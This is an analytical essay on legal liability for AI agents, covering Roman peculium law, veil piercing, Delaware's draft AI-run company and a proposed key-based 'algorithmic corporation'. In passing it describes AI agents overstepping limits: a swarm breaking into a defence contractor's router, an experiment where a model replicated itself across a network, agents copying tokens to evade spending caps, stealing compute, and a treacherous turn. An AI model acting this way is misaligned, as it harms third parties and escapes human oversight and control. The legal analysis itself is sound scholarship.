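The nearest Roman case was the sale of a slave who had debts. For a year after the sale, a creditor could sue the seller for whatever part of the peculium, the fund the slave managed, the seller had kept. The creditor could also sue the buyer up to the current value of the slave's peculium, even if the buyer had provided all of it. If the seller had handed over the whole peculium with the slave, the creditor could sue only the buyer.

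These rules would work well against an operator that closes an indebted business and passes the agent and its money to a friend. They would be unfair to a stranger who downloads the same public weights, funds the copy with $20,000 of new money, and then receives a claim from the original agent's suppliers. The buyer of a Roman slave, like the buyer of a ship, could ask about debts before agreeing on a price, but the stranger usually doesn't know that the suppliers exist.

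### Funds for swarms and ownerless agents

If a digital peculium covered accidents, the victim of a swarm could claim against the fund of the agent that started it. The subagents' budgets would be part of that fund, so the victim would not have to prove which subagent did what. But if the householder had set aside $20,000 and the defence contractor had lost $1 million, the fund would cover only 2% of the loss.

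A legislature could require $20,000 for every agent instead. The householder's thirty-three agents would then require $660,000, which few householders could provide. The requirement would also depend on how the operator divided the work. An operator could reduce it to $60,000 by giving the same task to three agents, without making the task any safer. A requirement based on what the whole group can do would avoid this, but somebody would have to assess each group.

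For networks with several owners, Heine and Quintavalla adapt the Roman claim that made owners share a trading fund with other creditors. A court would identify the owners who gained from the network, create a pool of money, and divide it among the victims. Their example is a group of pricing systems that learn to keep prices high together, so every owner profits. This approach fits the home-network case less well, because a faster internet connection is worth very little compared with a $1 million loss, and a pool based on owners' gains would be too small.

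Roman law offers only limited help with ownerless agents. After an owner died and before an heir accepted the estate, people could still make contracts with the slave, and the jurists allowed a claim on the peculium even though nobody then controlled the slave. However, somebody eventually had to inherit the slave. An owner could also escape a noxal claim by abandoning the slave. A modern version of that rule would reward a deployer for abandoning an agent as soon as it caused harm.

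A fund could still compensate the victims of an ownerless agent if an insurer or a public registrar held the money from the start. A court could then order payment without finding the owner or getting control of the agent's wallet. But someone would have to pay into the fund before the agent began to operate, and a person who releases an agent anonymously has little reason to do that.

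## Companies run by AI: existing company law and new proposals

A company owns its money, whereas the money in a Roman slave's peculium still belonged to the slave's owner, who could take it back. A company that runs AI agents could therefore give people the agents harm both a defendant to sue and a fund to collect from. How much this helps depends on who has to put money into the company and whether anyone else has to pay when it runs out.

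### What a company can do that an object cannot

A company is a legal person, but it doesn't have every right a human has. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, describe one view of legal personhood as a cluster of roles, some of which the law can grant without the others. A company can be an owner, a debtor or a claimant, but not a spouse. It acts through its administrators, the people with authority to decide for it. A legislature could let software make those decisions without giving it any rights of its own.

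Limited liability keeps a company's creditors away from its owners' savings, and company law also protects the company's money from the owners' creditors. Suppose a woman owns a courier company with $200,000 in the bank, and she personally owes a casino $500,000. The casino may be able to take her shares, but it can't take the company's money ahead of the company's own creditors. The same protection would matter to the victims of an AI agent, because a deployer that set money aside for them in its own account could lose it to its other creditors.

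Companies outlast the people in them, so a company that has replaced every employee and shareholder still owes its earlier debts. In the swarm case, the subagents have stopped running by the time the victim files a claim, but if a company had run them, the victim could still sue it.

A company can even be liable when nobody knows which employee did what. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew enough to commit the offence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way to prove an intention to deceive.

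This rule would suit a swarm. One Claude instance might have a record that the access point belonged to a defence contractor, while another approved the connection without seeing that record. If one company ran both, a court could treat the company as knowing who owned the access point and that the connection had been approved. The court would not have to find the instance that gave the approval, or decide whether the eighteen instances were one agent or eighteen. But the company would have to exist before the harm, and few householders would form one to speed up their internet connection. Even if a householder did, the OpenAI-based service would still belong to somebody else.

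### When courts look behind an underfunded company

A victim can recover little from a company with no money. Courts can sometimes disregard limited liability and make the owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The rules vary by state, but the victim usually has to show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and used it to commit a fraud or a similar injustice. Judges look for company money mixed with the owner's, missing records and too little capital, though too little capital is rarely enough by itself.

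The best-known example is *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966). Carlton was a shareholder in ten New York taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of liability insurance. After one of the cabs ran him down, Walkovszky sued Carlton as well as the companies. He alleged that the companies shared their finances, supplies, employees and garage, and that Carlton had split up the business to defraud people the cabs might injure.

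New York's highest court held that these allegations did not make Carlton personally liable. If the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky might be able to collect from all ten. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton was running the business as an individual, for example by moving company money in and out of his own accounts. The legislature had set the insurance minimum, and the court left any increase to the legislature. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented and would have held an active shareholder liable for starting such a company with too little capital for the accidents that were certain to happen. Walkovszky later amended his complaint to allege that Carlton ran the business personally, and the courts let that version proceed.

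Accident victims succeed less often than other creditors when they ask courts to pierce the corporate veil. In 1991, the legal scholar Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 American decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The rate was about 42% in contract cases but only 31% in cases about accidents and other wrongs, even though a supplier, unlike a pedestrian, can check a company's finances in advance.

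AI could make it harder to pierce the corporate veil. Owners who run several companies often get careless, paying one company's bills from another's account or forgetting to keep minutes, and victims use these lapses as evidence. Software can keep separate and complete accounts for a thousand companies at little cost. An operator could put two agents in each of ten companies and leave a victim less evidence than Carlton's ten taxi companies did. Running all twenty agents on the same weights would not by itself make the ten companies one business.

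Copying causes a related problem when a company closes. Someone who buys a business's assets normally does not take over its debts, but courts make an exception if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller. Many courts look for the same owners and managers in both companies. If an indebted company closes and the owner's friend starts a new company that runs a copy of its agent, the owners are different but the manager is identical software. Courts would have to decide whether that counts as the same management.

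### Software in control of an ordinary company

AI agents already do managers' work. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees. Such an arrangement needs no new law as long as a human or an ordinary company owns the business and is legally responsible for it.

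Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no humans behind it at all. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in an operating agreement. It has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
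2. The operating agreement commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. The person withdraws.

The program would control the company, which is a legal person, but would still not be one itself. Through the company it could own property, sign contracts and sue.

The third step is the doubtful one. Many states follow a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, objects that legislators never meant to allow companies without members and that courts should not read the statutes that way. A variation avoids the dispute by using two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that each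 has a member, though not a human one.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and warned of the consequences in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Courts can't imprison a program, and one that works alone has no accomplices who could betray it. Owning a company would also let the program hide that it is a program, since a bank or supplier would see only an ordinary business customer.

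LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this by requiring human control. States rarely know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to another state or country. Governments also compete for registration fees, so a government that enforced a strict rule would lose business to others. Later events support the point about control, since in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a 2021 federal law that required most small companies to report their real owners.

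The prediction about crime is less well supported, because an agent trying to avoid the law can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a company. Forming a company creates a public record, an address for delivering court papers, and assets that a court can freeze. In the ownerless case, the victim would be better off if the agent controlled one of Bayern's companies than if it had only a wallet. LoPucki's argument is strongest for agents that need bank accounts, premises or human employees, because a company makes these much easier to get.

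Some states have gone further and passed statutes for organisations governed partly by code. Wyoming did so in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022. Both statutes let an LLC use smart contracts to manage its affairs, typically by counting the votes of people who hold digital tokens and carrying out the result. Wyoming requires the contracts to be updatable, which would exclude code like the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash.

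These laws were not written for AI agents, which can choose how to complete a task rather than follow fixed rules as a smart contract does. But an agent with a wallet can hold tokens, so agents might end up with most of the votes in such an organisation. Tennessee law also appears to let one of these organisations found another, because the "person" who forms one can be a company. Members have limited liability, and neither statute requires the organisation to hold a minimum amount of capital to compensate people it might harm.

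### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has gone furthest towards a company form designed for AI. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a subcommittee was working on a supervised trial, or "regulatory sandbox", for AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

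An AI agent would manage the company's business. The AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one member, which must form and fund the company and choose the agent. The draft's chapter on AICs would let the member be a human or a Delaware company, but its chapter on the trial would let only Delaware entities apply, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals.

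Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, describes a plan for an AI business "with only a single human needed". The state is almost certainly Delaware, because the article appeared on 1 November 2026, while Delaware's draft was in the news, and an AIC would have a single member. But that member would not be a human during the trial. The draft does require a human contact for the regulators and provides for a human representative of the member, but neither would have to pay the AIC's debts.

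A committee of ten voting members, including Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general and chief justice, would decide which applicants to admit. The trial would last 30 months, and each test would have to finish within 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down. The secretary of state could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to close if the secretary had reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

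Before doing business with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a temporary trial and that Delaware does not endorse it, and say where to complain. The draft allows tests only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities. Read literally, this would limit AICs to dealing with companies and other organisations, but the references to consumer protection suggest that the drafters may have meant to include individuals. The disclosures would not help a stranger whose network the agent broke into.

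The draft also makes it easier to prove what a company knew and intended. It would presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact the agent holds or can work out from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. Ayres and Balkin propose a similar presumption of intent for AI programs generally. In the swarm case, nobody would have to show that any instance had a guilty mind.

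### Capital and insurance

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized" at all times. It must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that the secretary of state would set. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or easily sold securities. The draft gives no figure for the minimum and makes insurance optional.

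Insurers may find AICs hard to cover. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls them an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the people who run a company. An AIC has a member and a human representative, but no human directors.

The member would normally not owe the AIC's debts. The member could become liable if the company was underfunded when the harm occurred, if the member used the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, or if the member let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" much more broadly than usual, to include violations that the person should have known about.

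The draft might give much less protection than it seems to, because the member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts, the minimum is $100,000, and the agent causes a $1 million loss. The company now needs more than $1.1 million in assets to pass the capital test. Read literally, the draft would make the member add more than $800,000, enough to pay the victim in full.

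The drafters probably did not intend that. Under another section, the AIC's debts are its own and not the member's. The member can also dissolve the company at any time. Most unpaid creditors can then recover from the member only what the member received from the closing company. A court might therefore decide that the duty to add money covers only ordinary funding before an accident, in which case the victim would collect at most $300,000. Legislators could settle the question in a sentence, and the answer would determine whether the AIC has real limited liability.

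### Copies, forks and owners who disappear

The draft has no rule about copies, so the manager need not be a single running instance, and the same weights could manage many AICs. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and the member must update the summary if a change makes it wrong.

Suppose 2,000 AICs use the same invoicing model and one pays a forged bill. The cheated client can sue that AIC and collect from its funds. The other 1,999 companies owe nothing, which is fair to them, but they may have the same defect. Outsiders couldn't easily find them, because each company's public certificate would give its name, member and purpose but not its model. The operating agreement would describe the agent, but the draft doesn't require the company to file it publicly.

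A company form deals with forks better than a claim against weights would. The debt belongs to the AIC, so a student who downloads the same model owes nothing. The member could not escape by selling the AIC to a friend, because the buyer would take over all the seller's obligations as a member. But the draft does not stop a member from closing an indebted AIC and starting another with a copy of the same agent. During the trial, the committee could refuse to admit the new company. If the form became permanent without such a committee, creditors would depend on the ordinary rules on fraudulent transfers and successor companies.

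The draft prevents one kind of ownerless company by requiring an AIC without a member to wind up its business. A court can appoint someone to do this. The draft also bars an AIC from being a member of another AIC, so two AICs can't own each other. However, an ordinary LLC can be a member, and the draft does not clearly stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns another AIC. The ban would be easy to avoid unless it also covered indirect ownership.

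### Support for the plan and its current status

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that an AIC would give victims a defined entity to claim damages from, and that its logs would make the agent's conduct traceable. They also argue that if the United States offers no legal form that holds autonomous businesses accountable, these businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks, beyond the reach of any court.

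The strongest claim is that an AIC would give victims a defined target, although they often have one already. Air Canada and Google, for example, were easy to identify. An AIC would help most when an agent would otherwise have no solvent company behind it, but the people who run such agents are the least likely to apply for a supervised trial. This also weakens the argument about businesses moving offshore. A criminal would gain little from a scheme that requires logs, cash and a working off switch, even if a careful company might choose Delaware over an anonymous network.

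Outsiders would also have limited means of tracing what an agent did. The AIC would have to record every action its agent takes, but the records that participants give to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. A victim who sued could presumably ask the AIC for its own logs, but researchers and other customers would depend on what the committee chose to publish.

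Both writers also have an interest in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay is the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that the secretary of state would run the plan and that Norm Ai is building it. Delaware could also gain a new source of company fees. According to the local news site Spotlight Delaware, company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new company form would be "a huge benefit" to it.

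TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor about the draft on 26 October 2026, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states may do. On 19 November, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer has said that legislators will not consider it until 2027. It would need three-fifths of each house to pass.

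### The liability-shield objection

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, fears that AI personhood would let companies avoid responsibility. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) imagines a firm that sets up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, then lets it fail when things go wrong. Brakel argues that under the present rules AI systems are tools, and the companies that make them must answer for them. In war, AI personhood might similarly let a government blame its weapons for war crimes.

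Delaware's drafters openly want to offer limited liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part would be the chance to test an autonomous business with that protection. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has criticised the liability shield as too generous and poorly justified.

Supporters can reply that a firm can already limit its liability by putting an AI agent in an ordinary LLC with almost no money. The firm then risks only what it put in, unless a court pierces the corporate veil. The AIC would be stricter than an LLC in several ways.

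| | Ordinary American LLC | AIC in Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | Usually none | An amount chosen by the secretary of state |
| Owner's duty to add money | Only if the owner promised to | When the company fails the capital test |
| Compulsory insurance | Generally none | None |
| Record of decisions | Few requirements | A signed record of each action |
| No owner left | Usually dissolves, though some agreements may prevent it | Must wind up |

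The reply answers the claim that AICs would introduce limited liability where none exists. It is less convincing when a solvent firm runs an agent itself, as most deployers do. If the careful firm's bookkeeping agent breaks into a supplier's computer, current law leaves open whether the firm must pay for the agent's wrong as it would for an employee's. If the firm moved the agent into a well-funded AIC, the draft would protect the firm from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, and the supplier could collect only from the AIC.

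The firm would still be liable for its own carelessness, because the draft preserves liability for a member's own conduct. The draft would not protect a developer that was not the member. Brakel's firm would therefore often have to pay if it deliberately gave an AIC dangerous work. The liability shield would matter most when the firm had been careful, or when the victim couldn't prove it had been careless.

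The company behind the AIC may have little money. An applicant would have to prove that it had adequate capital when it applied, but the draft's continuing capital test applies to the AIC. If the company behind the AIC were an LLC that later ran out of money, the victim would have to get past the limited liability of two companies instead of one. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring accident insurance or a guarantee from a solvent parent company.

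### Whether copying makes AI different from rivers and firms

Brakel also argues that copying makes AI unlike anything the law has granted personhood. A river is a single thing, and a corporation acts at the speed of the humans who direct it. Someone can make thousands or millions of nearly identical AI systems overnight, all with essentially the same interests. If these systems had the right to vote or to free speech, they could overwhelm human voters and public debate.

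The argument about voting doesn't apply to an AIC, since companies can't vote. Large numbers of companies are also nothing new, because anyone can register a thousand LLCs by paying the fees. Copying would also supply a manager for each one. Carlton needed drivers, mechanics and bookkeepers for his taxi companies, whereas an operator with one good agent could staff a thousand companies with copies of it. A minimum capital rule could slow this down, since $100,000 per company would tie up $100 million, but a very low minimum would not.

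The US Supreme Court has protected companies' political speech since the 1970s, although Brakel places free speech outside the narrow set of rights that companies have. In *Citizens United v FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on companies' independent political spending, reasoning partly that corporations are associations of citizens. A company that an AI agent runs without human direction fits that description badly, but its member could argue that the company speaks for the people who own it.

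The Bank of New England was convicted without an identifiable human director to whom its decisions could be traced, which contradicts Brakel's claim that every corporate decision can be traced to one. Company law is useful partly because victims do not have to find such a director. Brakel asks a better question about whether taking money from an AI system affects it as a fine affects a person. The evidence on whether penalties deter AI agents is mixed. But an AIC's money comes from its member, so losing it would put pressure on the member even if it did not deter the agent.

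In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, separate "natural" personhood, which human beings have because of what they are, from "juristic" personhood, which the law gives to companies for practical reasons. They argue that natural personhood requires a single conscious subject that lasts over time. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. The most advanced systems make this problem worse because they are swarm-like, and it is hard to find one lasting subject among many short-lived copies.

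The difficulty of finding a single subject in a swarm of AI agents is a serious objection to giving it human rights, but not to recognizing a company that runs the swarm. Companies have no consciousness, and courts do not look for a single mind inside them. The difficulty is even a reason to prefer a company, because a victim can sue the company without having to identify one subject in the swarm.

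Hoel and Aguirre object to machine-run companies for a different reason. They fear that almost any rights for AI would be a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. In their view, Delaware's proposal would in practice give an AI agent corporate rights. A company that operates around the clock, needs few employees and can reinvest all its profits might acquire a great deal of property without ever breaking a law, and liability rules would not prevent this.

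How convincing this is depends on whether small grants of rights tend to expand. The history of corporate speech suggests they can, since courts extended rights that legislators had not written into company statutes. But Novelli and colleagues think courts are unlikely to grant AI systems personhood without legislation, and Idaho and Utah have banned it by statute. Delaware's draft would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it, and they could repeal it sooner. However, Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC permanent if the trial succeeds, and by then the state would lose fees by ending it.

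To prevent the slide, Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that courts be able to read their decisions, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. They also want developers to favour designs with minimal capacity for consciousness. The Delaware draft only partly meets these recommendations. It would register each company but not each agent or copy, and it would require a record of what the agent did without requiring an explanation of why. The member could dismiss the agent or close the company, but the agent would manage the business without routine human supervision, and the member could itself be a company.

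Supporters could accept a human with real authority to stop an AIC and still keep the rest of the plan. Requiring that person to approve ordinary decisions would be a much bigger concession, because it would remove the main reason for letting an agent run the business.

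## The algorithmic corporation and the registration of agents

Delaware's draft would let an AI agent manage a company, but it has no rule about copies of that agent. Arbel and colleagues designed their proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, with copies in mind. An A-corp is a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would provide a thin identity by linking each of its acts to a human owner, and a thick identity by giving AI systems with the same goals a reason to group themselves into lasting units.

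### How an A-corp would act

To check whether a company agreed to a loan, a bank asks whom the shareholders elected, whom the directors appointed and what that person had authority to sign. These questions have no useful answer when the staff are AI instances that copy themselves and disappear, so Arbel and colleagues propose relying on a cryptographic key instead.

The founder registers the A-corp under a unique number and discloses who owns it. Any later sale takes effect only once it is on the public record. The owner gives an AI manager the master key, a secret code that signs instructions in the A-corp's name. Whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, commit it to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens, which are credentials with narrower powers. A token might cover one kind of transaction up to a certain amount and date, and the manager can revoke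 it at any time. Many companies already control access to their software this way. If an employee's laptop is stolen, the IT department cancels that employee's access without changing anyone else's password.

A public registry would hold a matching public key for each A-corp. Anyone could use the key to check a signature, but not to forge one. Web browsers use the same technique to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The registry could also list the limits of each token, so a seller could check an agent's authority in a fraction of a second.

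Anything an AI did with an A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act and nobody else's. Unlike an employer, an A-corp could not argue that a subagent had acted outside its job, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate agent. An act done without the credentials would not legally be the A-corp's.

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form. They expect existing rules, such as piercing the corporate veil, to reach most owners who could have prevented the harm, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They are less clear about who could find out the owner's name. They want ownership on the public record, but they say that an A-corp's credential need not reveal its owner in an ordinary sale, and that investigators could obtain the name later. Having to go to court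 for the name would make a victim's claim slower and more expensive.

### One purchase under a $100 limit

In the home-network story, suppose the Claude agent in charge holds the master key of "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and gives each of its seventeen copies a token. Instance 1 may view the network settings but not change them, and instance 12 may authorise purchases up to $100. Instance 12 now tries to buy an $80 survey of local signal strength.

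1. The manager signs a token that states the $100 limit and gives it to instance 12.
2. Instance 12 sends the seller an order together with the token.
3. The seller checks the signature against the registry and confirms that $80 is within the limit. It does not need to know which model placed the order or whether that instance will exist tomorrow.
4. The A-corp's bank makes the same checks and pays.
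5. The signed order stays on record after instance 12 has stopped running.

If the purchase was part of a fraud, an investigator can follow the record from the order to the token, then to the master key, and then to the A-corp and its owner. Nobody has to decide whether instances 5 and 12 were the same agent. An order for $140 would fail the seller's check, like a card payment over the limit.

The record identifies the token but not the software that used it. A token is a file, so instance 12 could copy itself along with its token, and each copy could spend $100. A limit on each purchase would also not stop one instance from making fifty purchases of $99. To prevent both, the bank would have to keep a running total for each token.

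A thief who copied the master key could do much more damage. Arbel and colleagues treat whatever the signature system records as "the end of the story", which would make the A-corp responsible for the thief's purchases too. American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised charges to $50. The A-corp rule is harsher, but it would at least give the A-corp's managers a strong reason to guard the key.

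### Why lasting units might form by themselves

The keys and tokens connect acts to owners. Arbel and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that A-corps would sort AI systems into units with coherent goals without anyone having to inspect those goals:

1. An AI agent with any goal needs resources, above all computing power, because without it the agent cannot run.
2. Only A-corps can hold those resources, because the law gives AI systems no identity outside them.
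3. A manager that shares the master key with an AI that has different goals may lose everything, so it shares broad powers only with AIs whose goals match its own.
4. Managers will sometimes choose badly, but their A-corps will run out of money and be unable to pay for computing.
5. The A-corps that survive will behave like single agents with something to lose, so the threat of damages will influence them.

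In the example given for the third step, one Claude instance has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the A-corp's key. It might first let the Copenhagen instance research taxis to the airport, then let it book one, and give it more powers as it proved reliable. The Copenhagen instance might accept these terms because it can't buy anything without an A-corp.

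Exact copies are a simpler case. If an instance's goal is for any copy to finish the task, it can safely share the key with its copies. If its goal is to finish the task itself, the copies compete with it for the same money, and it should keep the key to itself. No court would have to find out which of these goals the instances had.

The third step requires AI systems to know their own goals and judge those of others. Arbel and colleagues cite early evidence that models can report some of their internal processes, but accept that managers will often be wrong. A further difficulty is that, in Hao and Ho's experiments, a little training changed which deployments a model treated as itself.

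But an A-corp may not need shared goals to survive. Human companies get useful work from people who don't care about the company's aims by paying them, auditing them and limiting what they can sign. A-corps could do the same with narrow tokens, and Arbel and colleagues suggest paying AI workers by letting them spend some of the A-corp's money on their own goals. The surviving A-corps might then be the ones with the best accounting, whatever their members' goals. Such an A-corp could still respond to the threat of damages, which matters most for deterrence.

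A more serious complication is that the human owner can take all the money out as dividends and close the A-corp. The AI managers then have nothing to lose, and people harmed by the A-corp can't collect compensation from it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the managers, but expect owners of profitable A-corps to leave some money for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. Victims would depend on the ordinary rules against emptying a company to avoid paying its creditors.

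### Agents that can do without an A-corp

The argument is weakest at its second step, because an agent may get resources without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues reply that copying an agent does not copy its money. They compare weights hidden in an online folder to "DNA in a test tube", harmless until somebody runs them. A company that sells computing power would rather deal with an A-corp, which it can sue over an unpaid bill, than with an unregistered copy. The original agent could pay for the copy, but would then have less money for its own work.

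An agent that steals computing power avoids all these costs. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every computer on an eight-computer network in four of five trials. Each generation left notes for the next, and the rate at which later generations got a model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The researchers had made breaking into the computers trivially easy, so the experiment tested whether the model could set itself up on new machines, not whether it could defeat real security. An agent that spreads this way owns nothing that a court could take, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to stop.

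A manager could also hide resources by paying a false invoice from an accomplice, who would use the money to run an unregistered agent. Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to help by not checking credentials, since checks cost money and may drive away customers. They conclude that the law should eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials in public dealings and require businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to banks. A narrower version would cover only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

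LoPucki warns that companies run by algorithms would move to escape regulation. Arbel and colleagues answer that a government can impose its rules where agents need access to something, such as the American market or large amounts of computing power. This is a good answer for an agent that needs customers, but an agent running on stolen processors may not need any.

### Acts that nobody signed

Arbel and colleagues imagine giving the Qwen agents in the home-network story a token that lets them view nearby routers and take notes. But an agent could connect to a router with a factory-set password by entering that password, without using the token. Read literally, the proposal would then treat the A-corp as having done nothing and the subagent as not existing in law, so it would attribute the intrusion to no one.

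That can't be the intended result, since Arbel and colleagues expect investigators to trace unauthorised network access through the signatures. Their rule suits contracts, because a seller can refuse an unsigned order, but the defence contractor had no such chance. A legislature would need a second rule making an A-corp liable for harm by any AI that it started or whose computing it paid for, with or without a signature. Signed payments to a cloud company would often help prove the connection, but if the agent ran on the householder's own laptop, there might be no payment to trace.

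### Strangers and very large losses

With compulsory registration, a stranger, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, would know whom to sue but might not recover any money. Arbel and colleagues set no minimum capital for algorithmic corporations (A-corps). They expect customers to avoid A-corps that look too poor to cover a large loss, but this would not help strangers.

Limited liability also weakens the deterrent their argument depends on. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can earn an extra $30,000 by skipping a safety check, with a one-in-ten chance of causing a stranger a $1 million loss. It has a 90% chance of gaining $30,000 and a 10% chance of losing its $50,000, so it gains $22,000 on average. An A-corp with $2 million would lose $70,000 on average, so it should do the check. Competition could make the problem worse, because A-corps that skip the check will usually earn more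 than careful ones until they cause an accident.

The argument from selection fails for one-off catastrophes. Markets remove bad managers through repeated failures that are small enough for everyone else to survive. Closing an A-corp after a disaster comes too late, and the prospect of losing the A-corp may not deter an agent whose goal the disaster would achieve. Arbel and colleagues list such catastrophes, and criminals who switch identities, among the challenges to their proposal, but none of their replies to objections deals directly with either. To prevent catastrophes, a legislature would have to rely on controls that apply before the harm, such as licences for dangerous work.

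### Whether there would be few A-corps

An operator that put each of 10,000 instances in its own A-corp would leave victims with 10,000 possible defendants, most with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues expect this to be rare because each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and splitting a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers.

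But Carlton's taxi companies and the shipping trade's one-ship companies suggest that businesses do split up when accidents are a large part of their costs. AT&T faces little of this risk because its conversations with customers rarely injure anyone. The number of A-corps, like the number of Delaware's AICs, would therefore depend mainly on how much capital each one had to hold.

The argument about shared goals is no reason to expect a small number of A-corps either. If every instance cares only about finishing its own task, the argument implies one A-corp per instance.

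### Replies to three objections

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. This answers the objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AI agents may not. But the evidence is mixed on whether present agents respond reliably to legal penalties.

AI safety researchers also worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals. An A-corp might help it collect the money it needs. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. An agent that can earn and spend lawfully also has less to gain from breaking the law, provided the owner leaves it some of the profit. They add that other A-corps would have reason to help stop a rogue one that threatened the trade they all depend on.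 But if thousands of A-corps ran on the same model, a common defect could make many of them become harmful at once, and the other A-corps would then offer no protection.

The last objection is that A-corps could gradually take control of the economy away from humans. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models do not all have the same goals. These measures depend on governments resisting pressure from very rich A-corps and their owners. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that humans could keep that control once machine-run companies had grown large.

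### Identifiers for single agents

A government could register agents without creating a new kind of company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues think such schemes could provide thin identity but not thick identity. Blycha and colleagues object that an identifier shows that an agent took part in an activity but not who is responsible for it. Both can be right, because an identifier leads to a responsible person only if its issuer recorded one.

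The identifier must also belong to only one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release can have the same version tag, so the tag identifies a group. The paper favors identifiers that come from cryptographic keys, which are unique even though no central office issues them. But an operator who copies an agent can copy its key too. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware, for example by storing the key in a chip from which software can't extract it. Someone could then copy the agent to another machine, but the copy could not sign as the original. The paper adds that even a perfect credential cannot guarantee what an agent will do, since the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

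Existing registers are much narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in a database before release. Blycha and colleagues object that this register records that a system exists but does not control what the system does when it runs, and that most AI agents probably fall outside it.

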